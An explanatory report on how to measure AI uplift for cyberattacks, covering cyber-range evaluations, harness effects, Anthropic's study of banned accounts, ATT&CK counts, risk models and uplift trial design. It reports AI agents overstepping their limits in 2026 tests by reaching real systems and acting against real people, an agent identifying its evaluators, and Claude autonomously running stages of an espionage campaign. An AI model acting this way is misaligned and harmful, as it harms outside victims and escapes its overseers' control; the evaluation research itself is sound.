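A mistake in the range's router also made the attack easier. Zorz reports that the designers meant agents to break into the outer machines first, but the mistake let them reach protected internal servers without doing so. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, and finding one takes some skill. But AISI would need to fix the router and repeat the runs to find out how often the models would have got past the outer machines. The error resembles the flaw in the DARPA data that let a useless detector catch attacks,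 since both were accidents in the test setup that changed the score.

Other conditions differed from those in many companies. AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they worked badly on the range's simulated machines. The software lacked recent updates. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today.

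The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the results therefore don't reflect how the public versions, which have safeguards on, would perform. Disabling safeguards is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but an attacker who has to get around refusals may achieve less.

Some limits of the test setup may have lowered the models' scores. AISI says that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

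Comparing the Astra models with GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes calls the "control model", shows only how newer and older agents differ when working alone. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That uplift would also depend on how often people reach the goal without the newer models.

### How much of the score comes from the harness

A harness can matter more than the choice of model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking machine one command at a time, with no menu of tools and no extra software to help it. The index is the average of two scores out of 100:

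index = (flaw-finding score + intrusion score) / 2.

The first score measures whether a model can find weaknesses in compiled software without the source code. The second measures how far it gets in a company network, with and without an employee's stolen login. Five of the 18 results show how the two scores combine.

| Model | Flaw finding | Intrusion | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
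| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Movement between machines |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | First access |

Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. When Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, the model "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5 and says the harness closed a gap of 67 points.

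That probably overstates the effect on the index. If the harness raised Sonnet 5's intrusion score to Mythos's 86 but left its flaw-finding score at zero, its index would be 43, slightly more than half of Mythos's 80. A fair comparison would also give Mythos the harness, since its score might improve too.

Weighting the two scores equally also affects the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above Muse Spark, although Muse Spark got further into the network and has the higher intrusion score. A defender worried about intruders who use known weaknesses would want the intrusion score by itself, while a software company might care more about the other score.

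A low score can also mean that a model refused to attack, even though it was able to. For example, one of OpenAI's general models refused a task that called for stealth, while a related model tuned for security work carried it out. Booz Allen concludes that organisations should assess the whole system, including the harness and its tools. That is the right approach for a threat assessment, but researchers who want to know what a new model adds still have to keep the harness the same.

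Booz Allen had a commercial interest in the findings. According to The Next Web, the company published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, and nobody had independently checked its claim that coordinated defences cut attackers' success by more than 95%. The harness result is still plausible, because RAND's 2025 challenges also became much easier when an agent with tools replaced a chatbot, although the models had changed as well. Booz Allen later published an addendum with tests of newer models, which replaces parts of the original ranking, so Sonnet 5's 15th place applies only to the first edition.

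### How much depends on the range

The choice of network can affect the results more than the choice of attacker. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments in which Claude Opus 4.6 imitated one of five known hacking groups. Another AI agent defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack began. The experiments covered each combination of the five groups, two ranges and two defending models once.

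All ten attacks on a simulated company network were counted as successes, while all ten on a simulated military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held regardless of which group the agent imitated or which model defended the network. Testing the agent on only one range would have given a success rate of either 100% or 0%.

The difference between the two networks is slightly less clear than it looks. In one experiment on the company network, the attacker took over two machines and got no further, and the researchers counted this as a success. In one on the military network, the attacker also took over two machines, but the researchers counted this as a marginal defence because the attacker broke in after the defender's session had ended. If both had counted as failures, the company network would have had nine successes instead of ten.

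Counting machines instead of wins also shows an effect of the defender. On the company network, the attackers' success rate was 100% against both defenders, but they took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when a much smaller model was.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference between the ranges to network layout. The military network kept its areas strictly apart, while the company network was more open. But the company network also contained preset passwords that attackers could use, and two ranges are too few to separate the effect of the layout from that of the passwords.

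The length of the attacks may also have affected the results. In earlier work, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over the company network completely and about 48 hours to take over the military one. Each attack in the new experiments lasted about five and a half hours. The researchers say more time would not have helped, because attackers on the military network had run out of ideas and kept repeating the same scans. But a complete takeover of that network was unlikely in the time available, so the military results are weak evidence that the AI defenders prevented one.

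Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the harness and the smaller defending model, and one works for the company that supplied the ranges. Their interest in selling AI security tools is a reason to replicate the results, but it doesn't explain why one network was compromised every time and the other withstood the attacks.

### Planted flaws and real software

A model that finds flaws planted by testers may still miss flaws in real software. In Booz Allen's tests, models from both countries scored close to the maximum on a small program with a planted weakness, but did much worse on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. The report says that nine leading models scored zero on this flaw, but also that Anthropic's leading models identified it and that Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web points out that the report never reconciles these statements,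 though on either account most of the models that found the planted flaw missed the real one.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses current software and devices rather than systems with planted flaws. In its FrontierCyber tests, a model succeeds only if it breaks into a widely used system under controlled conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model found several new flaws. GPT-5.5 had already found the most serious ones, and each success cost about the same with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

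Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper at the same price per token, which means they used fewer tokens.

A success against real software is strong evidence that a model can attack something outside a laboratory. But the test changes after each success, because Irregular reports the flaws so that the software's makers can fix them, and a later model may also learn about them from published fixes. A range with planted flaws stays the same for years, which makes it better for comparing models over time. Unlike AISI's ranges, Irregular's targets test only whether a model can break into one product, not whether it can then move through a company's network.

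MITRE's OCCULT framework (2025) for testing AI attackers includes multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods, and DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of them correctly. Other tests in the framework have a model act as an attacker in a simulated network. Reports should give the two kinds of result separately, because knowing how attackers move between machines is much easier than doing it on an unfamiliar network.

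### When every run succeeds

Once two models succeed in every run, their success rates can't be used to tell which is more capable. In April 2026, after testing Mythos Preview, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. Zero Energy was harder, but success rates on it did not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra either. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the earlier study that shares some authors with *Synthetic APTs*, found that AI attackers achieved 41% to 100% success across various ranges with no active defenders.

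Testers can restore some differences between models' scores by setting a tighter limit. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours or more. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have solved the range in at most 5 of 11 runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved it in at least 6 of 12. The same runs would then have given the two models different published success rates.

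AISI already uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks. It says that without the limit, models succeed so often that it can't estimate how long a task must be before they start to fail. Scores under the limit are comparable between old and new models, but they understate what the models can do with more tokens. They are useful for charting progress but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because real attackers can exceed the limit.

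Cost and speed stay informative without an artificial limit. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about 40% as much. If every attack cost the median amount, an attacker with $10,000 could pay to attack 59 possible victims with GPT-6.2 Astra and 23 with GPT-6 Astra.

The time a run takes depends partly on how fast the developer's computers run the model, and the cost depends on the developer's prices. If some runs fail, testers should divide the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. A model that costs $100 per run and succeeds half the time costs $200 per success, which is more than a model that costs $150 per run and always succeeds.

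Adding defenders makes a range harder and gives testers more outcomes to measure. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an Opus 4.6 defender tripled the time attackers needed on the company network and reduced the number of machines they took over by 45%. On the military network, it kept them out completely. In *Synthetic APTs*, the defenders never noticed the attackers in three experiments, and took between 8 minutes and more than 2 hours to notice them in the others. An attacker's success rate alone would not show most of this variation.

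But defended ranges are harder to keep constant. If the defender is an AI agent, a new version of its model changes the test, just as replacing a company's security team would. Testers who want to compare attackers over several years therefore need to keep one defender unchanged, and run separate tests with newer defenders to see whether defence is keeping up with attack.

### Isolation and believability

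An agent's score also depends on what it can reach outside the range and whether it believes the range is real. In 2026, several tests went wrong because agents reached real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all did so during security evaluations that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details.

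Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had paid too little attention to signs that the systems were real.

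AISI had a similar incident, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI explains that it wanted to test models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and that it had switched off the developers' filters for the same reason. On 28 July its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI later found that agents had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its riskiest evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its test design before resuming most of the paused evaluations around the start of October.

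Tighter isolation is necessary for safety, but it changes what the test measures. A real attacker can search for published research and download tools, so an agent without internet access may score lower than it would in a real attack. An agent with open access may reach the goal with help from a system outside the range, and its score then no longer measures how well it can attack the network the testers built. One compromise is to give agents a saved copy of useful websites and tools inside the range. Every model then has the same resources, though the copy gradually goes out of date.

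How realistic a range seems to an agent can raise or lower the agent's score. An agent that takes the range for an exercise may attack more readily and make less effort to hide, since it expects no harm or consequences, while one that takes it for a real network may refuse or act more cautiously. Telling a model that the network is simulated may therefore raise its success rate but make its activity look easier to detect than it would be in a real attack.

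Testers can't assume that agents will believe what they are told about the network. In an experiment summarised by AISI, an agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and identified one of the people operating it. To measure how an agent's beliefs about the network affect its results, testers could run the same model on the same isolated range with different descriptions of the network, and compare its refusals, alerts and success rate. If the results differed much, a single score would reflect the agent's behaviour under one description, not a fixed level of ability.

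## Do ATT&CK technique counts show how much AI helped a real attacker?

ATT&CK technique counts don't show how much AI helped a real attacker. A count covers the kinds of action the attacker used a model for, but not how much of the work the model did or what the attacker could have done without it. Anthropic studied people who had misused its models and found that dozens of medium-risk attackers had each used about as many techniques as the highest-risk attacker.

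### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious hacking. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts. The study left out other accounts Anthropic banned in the same period because there was too little detail about their activity to match it to ATT&CK.

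For each account, they summarised what the user had done, picked out the attack behaviour, and matched each item to a technique in version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques. The observations therefore seem to record whether an actor used a technique, not how often. Someone who asked Claude for one password-stealing script may count the same as someone who had it steal passwords from a hundred computers. One technique can also cover very different procedures, which had already made technique counts a poor way to compare security products.

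Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the actors used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing tools, mostly malware. Only 54 actors (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to others inside a network.

### How the risk score works

The researchers gave each actor a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score, by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
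|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | The actor's intent, technical sophistication and attempts to evade detection, plus other threat intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Suppose an actor with clear malicious intent builds working malware but has no known victims. The actor gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 60. Traditional risk formulas would multiply these numbers and give zero. Guru and colleagues chose to add them so that cases like this would still get defenders' attention. They acknowledge the drawback that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

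The number of techniques had a correlation of only r = 0.27 with the score, so differences in technique counts account for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27² ≈ 0.07). Technical sophistication had only a slightly higher correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the score.

The kind of technique was more informative. Actors who used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all actors.

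The median number of techniques also stayed at 16 from the first six months to the second, while the share of actors scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues saw more actors asking for help with work inside a victim's network, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

### What set GTG-1002 apart

The highest-risk actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had the maximum risk score of 100. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. But it used Claude for 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques.

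The difference was that Claude linked the stages and carried out most of them on its own. According to Guru and colleagues, it did the following.

1. It mapped the targets' internet-facing services.
2. It broke in through a public-facing server.
3. It collected credentials inside the network and used them to reach other systems.
4. It decided what to examine next, and changed its approach when it met systems it had not expected.
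5. It gathered tens of thousands of internal records, ready for removal.

The human operators set the overall direction and controlled the final transfer of data.

GTG-1002 used Claude Code, as did 80% of the actors in the study, so access to an agent doesn't explain the difference. But GTG-1002 had also built a harness that let Claude run ordinary security-testing tools itself instead of suggesting commands. Harnesses have made a similar difference to AI agents' scores in tests.

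Two attackers can use the same 30 techniques but get different amounts of help from AI. One asks the model for a script, runs it, reads the result and asks for the next. The other names a target and returns when the model has collected the data, which takes far less time per victim and makes it possible to attack several at once. Technique counts may often miss this difference, since THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that AI is making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already face.

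### How far to trust the study

The study covers only people whom one company caught. It leaves out attackers who used other developers' models, ran a model on their own computers or stayed unnoticed. These attackers may well differ from the ones who were caught. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that most AI attacks are noisy, but that some Chinese hackers use AI slowly and quietly to avoid detection.

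Selection could also have weakened the correlation between the number of techniques and risk. Suppose there are 100 malicious users. Forty use many techniques and are high-risk, 40 use few and are low-risk, 10 use many but are low-risk, and 10 use few but are high-risk. The correlation is 0.6. If the company misses 30 of the low-risk users with few techniques, because they attract the least attention, the correlation among the 70 it catches is only 0.3. The correlation among all malicious users may therefore be stronger than Anthropic's figure.

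An account also shows only part of an attack. The count leaves out anything the attacker did by hand or with another company's model, and one attacker may have several accounts.

One weakness of the score is that it depends partly on Claude's grade of each actor's technical sophistication, based on their prompts and use of tools. The researchers don't report how often human experts agreed with these grades. Errors in them probably matter little to the ranking, because when the researchers removed the grades from the score, the order of the actors hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order.

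They report no similar check for the vulnerability part, which is a bigger problem because that part awards points for what the model can contribute. A high score is therefore not independent evidence that the model contributed much. A more capable model could also raise people's scores even if their requests stayed the same. The link between lateral movement and risk may also be partly built into the scoring, since Anthropic's own safety classifiers supply some of the points for impact and may treat lateral movement as especially dangerous.

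The study's biggest gap is that it has no information on what these 832 actors would have achieved without AI, so it can't measure uplift. Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they give no counts from that time.

These objections don't overturn the finding that technique counts can't identify the most dangerous actors. A few counterexamples are enough to show this, and GTG-1002 and the low-risk actors with more than 30 techniques are sufficient. The finding depends on Anthropic's account of the campaign, but not on how the company weighted the score. The rise in risk over the year is much less certain, because better detection and better models could both have contributed to it.

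### AI in ATT&CK version 20

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has no way to record an AI agent running an attack from stage to stage. They propose new categories that would span the existing tactics, and say Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

The study used version 18 of the catalogue, and MITRE has released two major versions since. Version 19, released in April 2026, added a campaign that the security company SCYTHE describes as AI-orchestrated. Version 20, released in October, added techniques that MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled".

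Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* counts nine additions in version 20. Two are direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system instructions that make it act for them, either directly or through material the system reads. These techniques target AI systems, whether a person or an AI carries them out. Another addition is "anti-automation evasion", which, judging by its name, concerns getting past checks meant to stop automated activity. ATT&CK also has techniques for querying public AI services and generating content.

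None of these five techniques describes a model linking the stages of an attack by itself. That behaviour is hard to fit into a list of techniques, because each technique is one way of reaching an aim, while the linking happens between techniques. MITRE can describe it in a campaign entry, but a count of that campaign's techniques still won't include it.

Attack Flow, a project from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), comes closer to showing how much AI helped. It turns the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence that preserves the order of the actions and how they depend on one another. An analyst would still need to note whether a person or a model chose each action, because the sequence could look the same either way.

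Technique and tactic counts can also change when the catalogue is revised. MITRE says version 19 split the defence evasion tactic in two. An actor with 13 tactics under version 18 could have 14 under version 19 for the same actions.

### Counting the cost of each stage

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how to identify the stages at which AI makes an attack cheaper. Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods, and the researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks in the same way. They chose seven kinds of attack after studying more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in hacking.

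To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how many days a Google security specialist of middling skill would need to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

Weaponization, which includes preparing malware, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took an average of 36% of the resources. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installing the malware on the victim's machine took only about 3%.

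These shares show why stages shouldn't all count equally. For an attack with average costs, the saving is

share of total cost × reduction at that stage.

Weaponization accounts for 36% of the attack's cost, so if AI halves that cost, the whole attack becomes 18% cheaper. If AI makes installation free, the attack becomes only 3% cheaper. Each of these could be counted as one technique with AI help.

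The framework starts from attackers' costs without AI, so it includes the comparison that Anthropic's study lacks. But a few people from one company estimated those costs, and a criminal gang's may be quite different. Rodriguez and colleagues also didn't measure the savings directly. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, attempt 50 hacking challenges and used the results to judge where AI might cut costs. A model can solve a challenge without saving a real attacker much money, for instance if free software already does the same job.

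Attackers will also change their methods as AI makes some of them easier. If AI makes new software flaws easy to find, attackers may exploit them where they once relied on phishing, so the basket has to change too. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to update it for this reason.

### From stages to expected harm

A cheaper attack matters to society because it may lead to more attacks, more successful ones or more damaging ones. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, combines these effects in a set of risk models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate

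expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 20%, the expected harm roughly doubles to $41 million, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. This can happen even if the attackers use the same techniques as before.

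Murray and colleagues built nine such models, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The models still use ATT&CK, but as a list of stages the attacker must pass, each with its own probability. The researchers first estimated the factors for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help, then estimated how those factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

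The AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to how they obtained the estimates. Nine human experts worked on only one model, ransomware attacks on small companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood in for experts on the other eight. It sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which left out unlikely but very harmful outcomes and lowered the average. The reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI made those attacks less harmful.

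When human and simulated experts gave estimates for the same model, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding which assumptions people disagree about, because each factor has a number that others can challenge.

### Ten stages, each slightly easier

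Small improvements at many stages can add up to a large uplift. Take an attack with ten stages, all of which must succeed, and suppose the attacker has an 80% chance at each. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

If AI raises the chance at every stage to 90%, it becomes

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The attacker gains only 10 percentage points at each stage, but completes more than three times as many attacks. The technique count is the same with and without AI. If AI had helped at only one stage, the chance of completing an attack would have risen to 12%.

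The result depends heavily on how the stages relate to one another. The table uses the same 80% and 90% throughout.

| How the stages relate | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with one way through each | 11% | 35% | 24 points | 3.2 |
| Independent, with two ways through each | 66% | 90% | 24 points | 1.4 |
| Half of the targets well defended | 31% | 40% | 9 points | 1.3 |
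| All stages succeed or fail together | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 1.1 |

In the second row, the attacker can try another route when the first fails. If the routes have chances a and b and are independent, the chance that at least one works is

a + b − ab.

If each stage has two possible routes, raising each route's chance of success from 80% to 90% with AI raises the chance of passing the stage from 96% to 99%. AI still adds 24 percentage points to the overall chance of success, but the ratio between the chances with and without AI is much smaller because the attacker was already likely to succeed. This assumes that the attacker gets a second try. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the second route adds little. The two routes may also fail for the same reason, such as a security product that detects both.

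The third row has two kinds of target. Without AI, the attacker has a 95% chance at each stage against weakly defended targets and 65% against well-defended ones, which averages 80%. AI raises the second figure to 85% but does not change the first, so the average becomes 90%. Most successful attacks are against the weak targets, where AI makes no difference, and the uplift across all ten stages is only 9 points. In the last row, a single factor, such as whether anyone is watching the network, decides the outcome of every stage, so getting through ten stages is no harder than getting through one.

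Murray and colleagues allow for such links by asking for the probability of passing each stage given success at the one before. This is enough if nobody can reach a stage without passing all the earlier ones. They also assume that each stage either succeeds or fails completely, and they ask for one probability even where an attacker uses the same tactic several times. Repeated uses are unlikely to be independent, because a method that worked on one machine will often work on the next.

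Testers who measured each method at each stage separately would find success rates of 80% and 90% in all four rows. They couldn't tell from those rates whether AI added 9 or 24 percentage points to the attacker's overall chance of success. To find out, they would also need to watch some attackers attempt the whole attack.

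## How should an uplift test that uses emulation be designed?

Testers can use an emulation plan to prepare a range and check its defences, but they have to let the attackers choose their own actions. If the testers choose those actions in advance, they rule out most of the changes an AI model could have made.

### Why a replay can't show uplift

The argument has three steps.

1. An emulation plan fixes what the attacker does, including the order of the actions and the procedure for each.
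2. A model produces uplift largely by changing what the attacker does. It may suggest another route after a failure, write a better tool, shorten the gaps between actions, or let the same people attack more organisations.
3. Testers who replay one plan in both conditions hold all of this constant, so the outcomes can differ only by luck.

Let Y(s, d) be the outcome when a series of actions s meets a defence d. If attackers choose the actions s₁ with the model and s₀ without it, then

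U = E[Y(s₁, d)] − E[Y(s₀, d)].

A replay makes s₁ and s₀ the same, so U is zero whatever the model can do. Suppose the defences block a scripted attack at step 6. Real attackers might give up there without a model but find a way round with one. In a replay, both attacks stop at step 6, so the testers would wrongly conclude that the model added nothing.

Testers could replay the plan at two speeds instead. Suppose that after an alert, the defenders need 30 minutes to act, and the attacker needs 60 minutes to finish at a human pace but only 20 at an AI's pace. Only the faster attack succeeds. This is a useful finding about the defenders, but the testers chose both speeds, so they would need evidence that attackers with the model move that fast before calling the difference uplift.

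*Bounty Hunter* (2025), which describes software for emulating attackers, argues that realistic emulation involves planning as well as acting, and that software that plans the whole attack before it starts is therefore unsuitable.

### What scripts can still do

Even if this argument is right, an uplift test may still need scripts, because a script can isolate one stage of an attack, calibrate the defenders and supply a known baseline.

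Suppose testers want to know whether a model helps people move from one computer to others. Many novices would never get that far, so the testers can run the earlier stages by script and hand over to each participant at the same point, with the same stolen login and the same alerts already on the defenders' screens. The participants choose their own actions from there. The result is the uplift for that stage among attackers who have already reached it.

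Testers need calibration runs because defenders change during a trial. Suppose the testers replay a 40-action attack before the first session and after the last, and the defenders notice 30 actions the first time and 36 the second. People who attacked late in the trial probably faced a harder target. If most of them had the model, the trial will underestimate the model's uplift. Defenders also learn a script they have seen, so the testers need several scripts of similar difficulty.

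A replay provides a baseline for what automation can do without AI. If Caldera can reach the database on a range by following a prepared plan, a model that also reaches it has shown little beyond what existing software can do there. But someone who knew the network wrote that plan, and a novice without AI would not have it, so a replay can't replace a comparison group of people.

The reply is right about all three uses, and they make an uplift test more precise. But the test still has to measure uplift with attackers who are free to choose their own actions.

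### Three ways to bring in a model

Testers can give a model one stage of a fixed plan, a whole plan, or only a goal. In each case they need to compare results on the same task with and without the model, or they will have measured only the model's ability.

| What the model receives | What the comparison measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One stage of a fixed plan | Whether the model makes that stage more successful, faster or cheaper | Whether the attacker would have reached the stage, and what they would do next |
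| A whole plan | How much skill and labour the model saves somebody who already has a good plan | Help with choosing a route, and with finding another when the plan fails |
| Only a goal | The combined effect of planning, acting and recovering from failure | Which stage the help came from |

A one-stage test is the cheapest and suits a stage that experts consider a bottleneck, but testers risk choosing the stage where they already expect the model to help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against outcomes that cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier.

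Whole-plan tests are becoming easier to run because models can now write the plans. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), models turned reports on real attacks into Caldera playbooks, which then ran without human help. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote playbooks with an average of 27.3 actions and had an execution success rate of 84.22%. If that rate applies to each action, and an attack needs 27 independent actions to succeed, only about 1% of attacks would finish. Many actions may be unnecessary, so the real figure could be much higher. The experiment shows how much of the testers' work a model can do, but not how much better an attacker would do with the model than without it.

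### One intrusion, tested three ways

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compared how models performed with an expert's plan, with a plan they wrote themselves, and with only a goal. No human attackers took part, so the study doesn't measure uplift, but it shows how much the choice of test affects the result. The table gives the tasks that four of the five models completed in the simpler of two simulated intrusions.

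| Model | Expert's plan | Model's own plan | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |

Sonnet 4.5 carried out the expert's plan in 17 minutes. When given only a goal, it worked for more than three hours and still failed to get access to the final target. A good plan can therefore be a large part of the help an attacker needs. If testers give the same plan to people with and without a model, the test won't measure how much the model helps people make one.

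The number of completed tasks is also a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded. Opus 4.5, following its own plan, never obtained the administrator's credentials the plan called for, but it found another way in and read the protected file. A rule that required every step would have counted this successful attack as a failure.

The percentages are also hard to compare, because they measure progress through different lists of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 56% of a plan whose tasks it had chosen itself and 33% of the expert's plan, so the higher figure doesn't show that it did better without the expert.

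All these figures come from each model's best run out of several, so a typical attempt would probably go worse. The attacking model also judged whether each task had succeeded, although the researchers checked its judgments by hand in the runs that used the expert's plan.

### Decide what counts before the test

Vendors could report one product's results as either 100% or 36.8% because nobody had settled what to count. Before an uplift test, the testers should write down the unit, the denominator and the rule for success. For example, the unit could be one person's attempt at the whole attack, the denominator could be everyone assigned to the group, and an attempt could count as a success if the person copies a marked file out of the network within eight hours.

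The success rate depends on whether people who drop out are counted. If 9 of 20 people with a model succeed and 3 give up early, the rate is 45% among everyone assigned but 53% among those who stayed. A researcher who decided whom to count after seeing the results could pick the more convenient rate.

The drawback is that a rule written in advance may not fit what happens. Someone may reach the file through a mistake in the range, much as the agents on Zero Energy benefited from a faulty router. The testers should then report the result under the original rule and, separately, the result without the attempts that benefited from the mistake.

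### Keep altered ranges in reserve

Vendors could prepare for MITRE's rounds because they knew which group MITRE would imitate. A model may have a greater advantage than the vendors had if its training data includes a published solution to the range. Testers should therefore keep some versions of the range unpublished, with the same number of stages and similar weaknesses in different places.

OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might already have seen the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Its advantage over the older model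 therefore probably didn't come only from remembering published answers.

Altered ranges cost more to build and are difficult to make equally hard. Testers can try each version on people without AI, then choose at random which one to publish. Models that write emulation plans could reduce the cost by helping to check that each new version has a working attack route. Outsiders can't inspect a range while it is secret, but the testers can publish it after the trial and build another.

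### Include normal activity and active defenders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that cyber ranges may be unrealistic because they have no defenders. The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Adding defenders to a test can erase the measured uplift or increase it. Suppose 60% of people with a model and 30% of people without it reach the goal on an undefended range, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If defenders stop two thirds of the first group's successful attacks, because the model made those attacks easy to detect, and one third of the second group's, both groups end up at 20% and the uplift is zero. If the model had instead made attacks so hard to detect that defenders stopped only a tenth of them, the first group would have ended up at 54% and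 the second at 20%, an uplift of 34 points.

The defenders also need ordinary activity to watch. Without it, they could treat every login as hostile, just as some products in MITRE's tests raised alerts about almost everything.

Live defenders are expensive, and they tire or improve as the test goes on. Testers shouldn't tell them which attackers have the model, and each defending team should face equal numbers of attackers with and without it. The test needs more than one defending team, because otherwise the result would depend on that team's skill.

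### Report every attempt and publish the logs

MITRE marks results that a vendor obtained after changing its product. Uplift reports should likewise state the model's version and safeguards, the harness, the time and token limits, the number of retries, and any help from the testers. The number of retries matters because a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. A patient attacker can make all five attempts if the first failure doesn't alert the defenders, so a report should include both the first result and the best one.

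However, a detailed description of a good harness could help attackers build one, and developers may regard the details as a trade secret. A public report can give enough detail for readers to tell whether two tests used the same harness, and independent reviewers can see the rest.

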